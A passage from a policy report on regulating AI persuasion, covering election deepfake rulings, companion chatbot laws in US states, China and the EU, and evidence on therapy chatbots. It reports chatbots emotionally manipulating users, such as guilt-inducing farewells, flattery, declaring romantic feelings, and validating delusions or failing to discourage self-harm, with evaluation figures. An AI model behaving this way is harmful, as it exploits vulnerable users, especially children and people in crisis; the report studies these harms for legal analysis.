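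AB 2839 prohibited deceptive election content that was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in a result, and let anyone who received such content sue. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged the law. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

Because the law regulated speech by its content, the state had to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that the law served a compelling interest through the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes was a compelling interest but found that California could have used a less restrictive law. The law also favoured one viewpoint, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not flattering ones. It favoured some speakers too, because candidates could post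 fakes of themselves with a disclaimer.

California argued that the law resembled existing rules against fraud because the falsehoods were meant to manipulate voters. Mendez replied that intent to deceive and manipulate is not enough for fraud, which also requires that someone relied on the falsehood or suffered an actual injury. The same reasoning would threaten a law that banned political messages simply for being "manipulative".

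Earlier the same month, Mendez had struck down AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove election deepfakes that users reported. Elon Musk's company X had challenged the law (Bloomberg Law, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. California has appealed. The state's separate requirement that candidates and political committees disclose AI in their advertisements was still in force when the court first blocked AB 2839 in 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads*, 2024).

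The free-speech objection has merit apart from American law. Emotion is a legitimate part of politics, and people have good reasons to fear a war or be angry about an injustice. Officials who could punish manipulative appeals would have to decide whether an advertisement about flooding frightens people too much, and they might well judge their opponents' advertisements more strictly than their own side's.

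### Regulating hidden targeting instead of content

A rule about how a campaign selects people avoids some of these problems. Suppose a law banned using an emotional state inferred by software to decide who receives a persuasive message, or when. A regulator could enforce it by examining the data and the code, without judging the message. The law would apply equally to both parties, and a candidate could still make any argument to the public.

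The Supreme Court let a comparable rule stand in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). Political consultants who wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones had challenged the federal law restricting them. The court struck down an exception for calls collecting government debts, because it favoured calls on one subject, but kept the general restriction, which still applies to political calls.

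*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) shows that a restriction on data can count as a restriction on speech. Vermont had stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing, but let others use the same records for other purposes. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it singled out particular speakers and a particular kind of message. A ban on emotional targeting that applied only to political campaigns would have a similar weakness, since it would depend on the topic of the message. A ban that covered both commercial and political persuasion would be safer, though courts might still object if it prevented a charity from sending a helpline number to people in distress.

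A disclosure rule is probably easier to defend in court than a ban. *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court decision that freed companies to spend money on elections, also upheld requirements to reveal who paid for political advertisements. A state could require a campaign's chatbot to say who it works for and whether it uses an estimate of the voter's mood. Telling voters whose side a chatbot is on may reduce its influence more than telling them it is an AI. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased. The duty to disclose should fall on the campaign. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making news websites publish details of the political advertisements they carried, partly because the law burdened publishers instead of the people who bought the advertisements.

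## Writing rules for companion chatbots

China and at least twelve US states have adopted rules for companion chatbots since 2025, and the European Commission has proposed some for children. However, the largest trial of prolonged chatbot use found only small differences in loneliness and dependence between designs. Researchers have run larger trials of political chatbots, but few laws deal with them.

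### Why regulators singled out companions

The strongest reason for writing rules for companion chatbots is that some teenagers have died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. Adam Raine, a Californian, died in 2025, and his parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a teenager in Florida who died after a chatbot appeared to encourage the suicide.

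Children also use these products at younger ages than the companies' terms allow. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 16% regularly used AI companions, although most such services exclude children under 13. Across all ages surveyed, half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all respondents. Galissaire points out that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to look for a companion. In China, Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people.

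The California Legislature's analysis of SB 243, the state's first companion chatbot law, describes chatbots that send inactive users messages such as "I miss you" to make them feel guilty. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor of a 2026 New York law complained of chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them.

General laws are poorly suited to dealing with emotional manipulation by chatbots. The AI Act's ban requires significant harm, and the FTC does not ordinarily consider a practice unfair because of emotional harm alone. A law written for companion chatbots can specify the conduct it covers, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the conduct harmed anyone. Child safety bills also attract votes from both parties. California's Senate passed the state's second companion chatbot law 39 to 0, and the Assembly passed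 it 64 to 4.

Special rules are easier to justify for children than for adults, because children have less experience of relationships and are less able to judge what a chatbot is designed to do. But the largest trial included only adults, so lawmakers who write rules for teenagers rely mostly on surveys and individual tragedies.

### Choosing the products, the users and the conduct

Drafters have to decide what counts as a companion chatbot. The CHAT Act, a federal bill, would cover software whose primary purpose is to simulate friendship, companionship or similar interaction, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act*. That includes Replika but probably not ChatGPT, the chatbot Raine used.

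California's SB 243 defines companion chatbots by their capabilities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, they give human-like responses, can meet a user's "social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. A general chatbot with a memory may well fit this definition. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska go further and cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Nearly all the state laws exempt customer service and other narrow uses.

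The UK government instead plans to restrict "intimate functionalities" for people under 18. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* warns that if the term covers only features for sexually explicit interaction, the rule may not apply to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even though people use them for companionship. It also argues that sexual content was never the main harm, because a chatbot can make a teenager dependent without saying anything sexual.

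A law for minors must also specify what a company has to know about a user's age before its duties begin. If they begin only when the company knows that a user is a child, it has an incentive not to find out. Most of the state laws therefore also apply when the company has reason to know. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content. The strictest laws treat every user as a child until the company has established otherwise.

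The kind of conduct a law restricts mainly affects how it can be enforced. If a law prohibits certain outputs, such as a chatbot's claim to be lonely, a regulator can prove a breach with a transcript. If it restricts a design feature, such as memory or notifications, a regulator can check the settings. A law that prohibits a result, such as emotional dependence, covers tactics nobody has thought of yet, but enforcing it requires evidence about users over weeks or months. JCOTS advises legislators to regulate design features rather than content. This also helps American states because courts are most suspicious of laws that restrict speech based on its content.

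### California's two laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines "companion chatbot" but not "manipulation" or "dependence". It requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. To run a companion chatbot, a company must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users in crisis to a hotline or similar service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

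According to the Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally. The legislature removed that duty before passing the bill, so a companion chatbot that pleads with users to stay can still comply with it.

In the same session, legislators passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. According to the California Legislature's summary of *AB 1064* (2025), the bill would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared this would amount to a complete ban for minors.

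The legislature tried again with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes it as part of a package on children's internet use. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from producing certain kinds of output for children. *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla), a summary by the bill's authors, lists among these excessive praise or flattery, romantic roleplay, and emotionally manipulative outputs that tend to foster reliance and isolate children from family and friends.

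This is closer to a definition of manipulation than anything in SB 243, because it identifies the tendency that makes an output objectionable. The law also regulates design. By default, a child's account has a time limit, restricted memory and no notifications, and only a parent can change these settings. Families can sue over some violations. The law requires risk assessments, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) describes as annual, and independent audits, whose reports stay confidential.

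*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company must either determine every user's age or apply the children's protections to everybody. According to the paper's summary, companies will use an age-bracket signal, required by another California law, that the user's device or app store passes to the app.

### New York's two laws

New York's 2025 law covers companions that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It applies to users of all ages and requires a suicide protocol and a notice, repeated every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human. Like SB 243, it doesn't prohibit manipulation.

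The second law, S9051B, is far more ambitious. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* says the sponsor developed it with the state attorney general's office and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not provide to minors:

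- suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- expressing personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- raising the user's emotions without being asked
- using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago
- deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature
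- any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professionals and appropriate adults
- putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- sexually explicit material

The law doesn't use "manipulation" or "dependence" as a test, so the attorney general doesn't have to prove either. It calls these items design features but defines most of them by the outputs they generate, so a transcript may be all the evidence the state needs.

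It applies to almost any generative AI that holds an "ongoing" conversation in ordinary language. A homework or coding assistant is exempt only if it can't respond on other subjects, so the general chatbots most students use aren't exempt. Brinsa cites the Future of Privacy Forum's observation that unsolicited emotional questions, which helped define a companion in the 2025 law, are now an unsafe feature for minors. A product that meets the old definition therefore can't be offered to minors in that form.

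A company breaches the law if one of these features appears "at any point" in an interaction, and the text doesn't mention a pattern. Suppose 100,000 minors each receive 50 replies a day, and one reply in 10,000 contains a forbidden emotional appeal. That makes 500 such replies a day. At the maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation, the company could owe up to $12.5 million for each day if every reply counted separately. A court might count violations differently or impose much less, but the company can't know that in advance. SB 1119's "reasonable measures" standard gives a careful company a defence that New York's text doesn't expressly provide.

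The law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but it also forbids the twelve features unless the company has used an approved method to check the user's age. These two parts can fit together, although Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* calls them a contradiction. A company that skips the check has to treat the user as a child. If it does a proper check and mistakes a 17-year-old for an adult, it doesn't actually know she is a minor and probably hasn't broken the law.

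### Other states and Congress

Companion chatbot laws are tricky to count because some states regulate only mental health chatbots. Tobey and colleagues exclude those states and find twelve with companion laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency.

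**Connecticut** prohibits offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" listed harmful interactions. This revives the approach that Newsom vetoed in California. It lets the state act before a child is hurt. But a general language model can produce almost any kind of text, and years of news reports have made most kinds of harmful reply foreseeable. Unless courts read "capable of" to mean capable despite reasonable safeguards, even careful companies will be in breach.

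**Washington** requires companies to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, whereas several other states require this only for minors. For minors, Washington also requires reasonable measures against a list of manipulative techniques, including simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end the conversation. This description is specific enough for a company to test for the tactic without having to predict whether a child will become dependent.

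**Colorado's** law applies broadly. It requires companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages and to escalate their response when users show repeated or severe signs of crisis. The attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026 that may affect how the state enforces these general terms. Until the rules are final, companies must rely on the statute.

Congress has not enacted a law on companion chatbots, but members have introduced several bills. The GUARD Act is the strictest. Dupré's *New Law Would Prevent Minors From Using AI Chatbots* reports that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it to keep everyone under 18 away from AI companions. The CHATBOT Act, which four senators from both parties introduced on 28 April 2026, would rely more on parental controls, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental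 Controls*.

The US Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require child safety by design and independent audits, and prohibit advertising targeted at children. The Office of Senator Curtis' *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (2026) lists unhealthy emotional dependence as one reason for the bill. The Youth AI Privacy Act, also before the US Congress, includes a finding that chatbots' safeguards weaken over long conversations. This is especially relevant to companion chatbots, which are meant for long conversations.

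### China's interim measures

China's measures have been in force since 15 July 2026 and protect adults as well as children. They cover services that simulate a person's personality and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

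Article 8 prohibits excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. It also prohibits using emotional manipulation to induce "unreasonable decisions" that harm users' rights and interests. Neither "emotional manipulation" nor "dependence" has a precise definition, so officials have a lot of discretion. The rule on manipulation focuses on its result, as the EU's AI Act does, but unlike the Act, it doesn't require significant harm.

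Other duties are more concrete:

- Users get a reminder of how long they have been using the service after every two consecutive hours.
- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, a pop-up must say that the content comes from AI.
- If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help.
- If a user's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.
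- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.

The exit rule addresses the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied. It covers pleas to stay and hints that the chatbot has more to say. A regulator can enforce it without showing that anyone became dependent.

Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services, and every user identified as a minor gets a special mode with time limits. Parents can see summaries of how a child uses the service and block particular characters. Companies must display risk warnings for older people, give them guidance on healthy use and respond promptly to requests for help.

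The final version is stricter in some places and looser in others than the draft the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025. The draft would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent, and it lacked the final version's outright ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors. It would also have required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke explicitly of suicide, while the final version requires intervention but doesn't specify a human takeover. The draft prohibited services that simulated an older user's relatives, but the final version does not, so a widow may still be able to talk to a simulation of her late husband.

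Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that apps have completed these steps. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation endangers life and causes harm, which is tiny for a large company. But authorities can also suspend new registrations or shut the service down, which is a much greater threat.

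Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's main AI services, announced they were suspending their AI agent features around the time the rules took effect. Xinhua reports the suspensions together with the new rules but doesn't give the companies' reasons. If the rules were the cause, some companies evidently found suspending a feature easier than making it comply.

### Article 14 of the EU KIDS Act

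The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Article 14 would apply both to AI companions and to "general conversational chatbots" that minors can use. Its central provision, Article 14(1)(a), would forbid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). A regulator could act before a child became dependent and wouldn't have to prove significant harm.

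The proposal doesn't clearly distinguish dependency from ordinary attachment. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises to always be there. Each message seems harmless, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion instead of other people. A provider has to predict this before launch, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

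According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. The wording of Article 14 is narrower than her description, since it would allow a simulated friendship that was unlikely to create dependence.

Roeingh notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce relationship-like behaviour. This gap may matter less than it seems, because the provision covers "system behaviors". A company therefore couldn't defend a clingy chatbot by saying that nobody designed it that way.

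Article 14(1)(b) would stop chatbots, by default, from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. The Commission reasons that persistent memory accumulates sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns. The article makes an exception for information necessary for safety, so a chatbot could use the fact that a child had spoken of suicide the night before. New York's memory restriction has no such exception and, read literally, would forbid a chatbot from using that disclosure to protect the child.

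According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, these duties would apply unless the provider had used age assurance to establish that a user was over 18. The authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce them. The proposal would generally bar children under 13 from having social media accounts, but it sets no minimum age for companion chatbots. Instead, parents would control younger children's access to chatbots. Galissaire questions whether evidence supports treating social media and companion chatbots so differently, and reports that 42% of the French parents surveyed get no support in helping their children with generative AI.

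### The texts compared

| Text | Products covered | Main duties | Who it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | AI notice and suicide protocol | Everyone; extra duties for known minors | In force |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots | Measures against flattery and reliance; parental controls; audits | Minors, and users of unknown age | Signed 10 September 2026 |
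| New York's 2025 law | Companions that remember users and ask about feelings | AI notice, three-hour reminders, suicide protocol | Everyone | In force |
| New York S9051B | Most general chatbots | No use of twelve listed features | Minors, and anyone the company hasn't checked | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Bots that simulate human conversation | No offering bots foreseeably capable of listed harms | Mainly minors | Takes effect in 2027 |
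| Washington | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship | No claiming to be human; measures against listed techniques | Everyone; extra duties for minors | Takes effect in 2027 |
| Colorado | Bots that simulate human conversation | Age estimation, crisis escalation, measures against manipulation | Everyone; extra duties for minors | Takes effect in 2027; rules proposed |
| GUARD Act | AI companions | Ban on access | Minors | Federal bill |
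| China's interim measures | Services for continuing emotional interaction | Reminders, crisis intervention, unobstructed exit | Everyone; extra duties for minors and older people | In force |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Companions and general chatbots | No features likely to create dependence; no memory by default | Minors, and users of unknown age | Proposal |

### A bot that says it will be sad

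Suppose a 15-year-old tells her companion chatbot she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be sad if she logs off. It has told her it is an AI, and she isn't in crisis.

This reply is lawful under SB 243 and New York's 2025 law, because neither prohibits emotional pressure. From January 2027 it will almost certainly breach S9051B, because it suggests that the chatbot feels human emotions and it makes an emotional appeal, either of which would be enough. The company could escape liability if a proper age check had wrongly classified her as an adult, but not if it had relied on a false birthday she typed in.

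Washington's list describes the same conduct, but the company only has to take reasonable measures to prevent it. If it tested the chatbot's farewells and this reply was a rare failure, it would have a good defence. SB 1119 is harder to apply. One sad goodbye may foster reliance, but it doesn't obviously isolate the girl from her family and friends, so a case would be stronger if the chatbot said such things every night. In Connecticut, the reply matters less than whether the company should have foreseen that its chatbot was capable of a listed harm. If it should have, it was already in breach when it offered her the chatbot.

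In China, a company has probably broken the exit rule if its companion chatbot keeps talking after a 15-year-old girl has asked to leave. If she had only mentioned being tired, the authorities would have to use the vaguer rule against inducing dependence. She doesn't need a guardian's consent at her age, but her companion is not allowed to be a virtual boyfriend.

Article 14 of the KIDS Act would apply to a chatbot's design. A chatbot that regularly expresses sadness when users say goodbye probably simulates a relationship in a way likely to create dependence, but a single sad reply would be weak evidence of this. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using companion chatbots at all.

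If she were 19 and the company had verified her age, most of these protections would no longer apply. The main exception is China's exit rule, which doesn't depend on age.

### Objections to the new laws

Critics complain that terms such as "flattery" and "emotional appeals" are too vague. Brinsa cites the Future of Privacy Forum's example of a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which might be encouragement a frightened child needs or prohibited flattery. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the New York law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools, and that its vagueness raises First Amendment concerns.

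Supporters can answer that a precise list is easy to evade. A company forbidden to make its chatbot say "I'll be sad" can make it say "Luna's eyes fill with tears". New York's attorney general can also clarify the law through regulations. These points justify some breadth, but not penalties for every isolated output. Washington's approach names specific techniques and requires reasonable measures against them, which seems fairer to companies and no less useful to children. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports Article 14 but also asks for clearly defined and independently verified protections.

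Memory limits also create a more practical problem. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. Under S9051B, the chatbot might not be allowed to use what she told it. A safety exception like the one in the KIDS Act would solve this without allowing the kind of memory that makes a companion seem to know her.

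Restrictions may also deprive lonely people of something they value. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that bans stop young people from using chatbots for legitimate purposes, and recommends better parental controls instead. Some teenagers have nobody else to confide in, and may be afraid of a parent. In the French survey, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. The usual reply is that comfort from a chatbot may discourage children from seeking it elsewhere. Neither side has good long-term evidence about teenagers, which is a reason to limit how chatbots pressure users to keep talking before limiting the comfort they offer.

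Roeingh emphasizes that the KIDS Act targets the design choices that turn companionship into dependence, not companionship itself. New York's law is harder to defend on this ground, because a chatbot that can't express affection, ask how a child feels or remember a problem she had yesterday is hardly a companion, even if it never manipulates her.

Laws for children also affect adults, because a company can't tell which users are children without checking everyone's age. A widower in New York who refuses an age check will get a chatbot that isn't allowed to use what he told it last week about his wife's death. The New York law limits the loss of privacy by requiring companies to offer a choice of methods, including at least one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must also delete the information immediately after the check,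 unless another law requires them to keep it. Adults who don't trust these safeguards still have to accept the children's version.

Lawmakers could apply a version of China's exit rule to users of all ages, so that at least one protection wouldn't require age checks. Companies would have to let users leave without pleas, guilt-tripping or last-minute enticements to stay. A regulator could test this by saying goodbye to the chatbot a few hundred times. American courts might still treat the rule as a restriction on speech, but a state could argue that it protects a customer's decision to stop using a product and doesn't regulate the rest of the conversation.

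## Writing rules for therapy and mental-health chatbots

A rule that lets users leave without pressure suits a companion chatbot, but a therapist may have a good reason to ask a patient to stay. If a man tries to end the session whenever his brother's death comes up, pointing this out may help him. Therapy works partly by influencing people's feelings, so lawmakers can't simply forbid a therapy chatbot to do that. Some US states have instead restricted who or what may offer therapy. By September 2026, at least eight had laws specifically about mental-health chatbots, according to Tobey and colleagues.

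### How therapy differs from other conversations

Patients have to talk about feelings such as loneliness, shame or fear for therapy to work, whereas shoppers don't have to reveal them to a sales chatbot. A company that runs a therapy chatbot can therefore learn its users' weaknesses without inferring their emotions, and it can hardly claim that it didn't know they were vulnerable.

Trust is also part of the treatment. Therapists call their working relationship with a patient the "therapeutic alliance", and patients who feel a stronger one tend to do better. The same trust would make a sales pitch or bad advice more persuasive.

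*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten guidelines and manuals that major health institutions in the US and UK publish or recommend. These call for empathy, but they also tell therapists to challenge a patient's thinking, avoid going along with delusions and arrange hospital treatment when necessary. A sycophantic chatbot may seem empathetic but fail to do these other things.

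Chatbot companies don't hold the kind of licence that a human therapist can lose for exploiting a patient. A company that charges a monthly subscription also loses a customer when a patient no longer needs its help, which is the outcome a therapist is supposed to work towards.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth team built by tuning a language model on expert-curated mental health dialogues. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to Therabot or a waiting list, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. After four weeks, depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

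Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51% drop in depression symptoms. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, since people on the waiting list improved 43% as much as those using Therabot. The 3.5-point difference between the groups is still a good result for four weeks.

Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them. They stepped in 28 times, 15 over safety concerns and 13 to correct inappropriate replies, or about once per thousand participant messages. Moore and colleagues note that the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. It therefore tested a supervised chatbot on people less likely to come to serious harm.

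*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports a larger trial in Israel of Kai, a commercial chatbot whose developer collaborated on the research. The trial assigned 995 distressed university students to Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety on a 21-point scale was 2.17 points lower with Kai than with group therapy and 2.15 points lower than on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore had no measurable effect on anxiety, which makes it a weak comparison. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that Kai reduced depression more than the waiting list did, but not more than group therapy, and that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up.

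ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events, but the trial assigned only 336 people to Kai, the AI agent, which is too few to rule out rare ones.

A study without a comparison group can make a chatbot look much more effective than it is. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 US adults who used a model trained for mental health. Their depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations within ten weeks, which would be a large effect if the chatbot had caused all of it. But people often start using such a product when they feel at their worst, and many would have recovered somewhat without it. The researchers, some of whom worked for the company Slingshot AI, also classified 57.2% of participants as not responding.

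The benefits look more modest when trials are combined. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, describes an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which generative chatbots reduced depression by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen chatbot user would be less depressed than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 56% of the time. A more cautious calculation could not rule out zero effect, and the reduction in anxiety was not significant. Only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers ten trials and also finds a small benefit for depression and none for anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports a larger average benefit for depression, 0.46, but the estimate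 is so uncertain that the true effect may be zero.

Few trials have lasted long. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports one that gave 400 people who were pregnant or had a young baby either a chatbot or monthly children's books. After a year, the two groups had almost the same levels of anxiety and depression. The chatbot covered maternal health in general, so the trial didn't test therapy, but it suggests that access to a helpful chatbot doesn't necessarily improve mental health.

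### Unsafe replies and stigma

A chatbot can produce an average improvement and still give a few dangerous replies. Moore and colleagues wrote ten messages that suggested serious symptoms. In one, a user who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges. In another, a user who believes she is dead wonders why everyone is acting normally. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time, and the better of them only about 45% of the time when the message expressed a delusion. Five public therapy bots averaged around 50%, but each received only ten messages, so their individual results are rough.

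The researchers also described fictional people with various conditions and asked the models questions such as whether they would work closely with them or have them as neighbours. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama model did so 75% of the time. The answers showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression. The researchers acknowledge that a chatbot that gives such answers about fictional people won't necessarily treat a patient badly. The unsafe replies are more worrying because a real user could have received them.

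### Delusions in long conversations

Some users have come to believe that a chatbot is conscious, or that it has revealed their special importance to the world, and the chatbot has agreed with them. JCOTS notes that *The New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year. *Lost in Delusion* cites research in which training a model to be warmer made it validate more incorrect beliefs, so the warmth that makes a chatbot seem suitable for therapy may also make it dangerous to someone losing touch with reality.

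Case reports can show that this happens and what the chatbot wrote at each stage. They are much weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the illness. A person who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and journalists hear about the cases that end badly. International studies have found that roughly 25 in 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year. At that rate, 200,000 of 800 million users would have one each year even if chatbots had no effect. Fifty cases can't show whether the real number is higher. A review of 119 papers, described in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), lists 22 types of mental health harm from chatbots but concludes that their frequency remains unclear.

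*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models still encourage delusions. It uses real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Each model reads part of a conversation and writes the next reply, which another model then judges. The table shows how often replies contained delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, or relational behaviour, such as declaring romantic feelings.

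| Model | Delusional behaviour | Relational behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |

The original figures are high because the researchers chose passages where the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, and it did better when run again. The fairest measure of OpenAI's progress is therefore the large fall from 50.3% to 15.6%. But newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour at a rate of 27.0%, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

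When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

The test's judge agreed with human reviewers only 77.9% of the time. Each model also had to continue a conversation that another chatbot had already steered towards delusion, so the results don't show whether the newer model would have let the conversation get that far.

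### Banning AI therapy or claims to provide it

Illinois has the strictest approach. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The governor signed the law on 1 August 2025, and the state's professional regulator said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals", according to Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*.

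Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but they need the patient's written consent if it records or transcribes sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with patients or detect emotions. A therapist therefore can't use software that flags signs of despair in a patient's voice, even if the patient wants her to.

The ban is fairly easy to enforce against an app that advertises therapy, because the state doesn't have to prove manipulation or harm. But it makes no exception for products that work, so a clinic in Illinois couldn't offer Therabot to its patients even if a therapist read every message.

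Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, bars companies from suggesting that their AI can provide professional mental health care or that a character in their product is a therapist. It also bars them from offering AI specifically programmed to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. Moore and colleagues found that a Character.ai bot falsely presented as a therapist, "Licensed CBT Therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for depression), had accumulated nearly 20 million chats.

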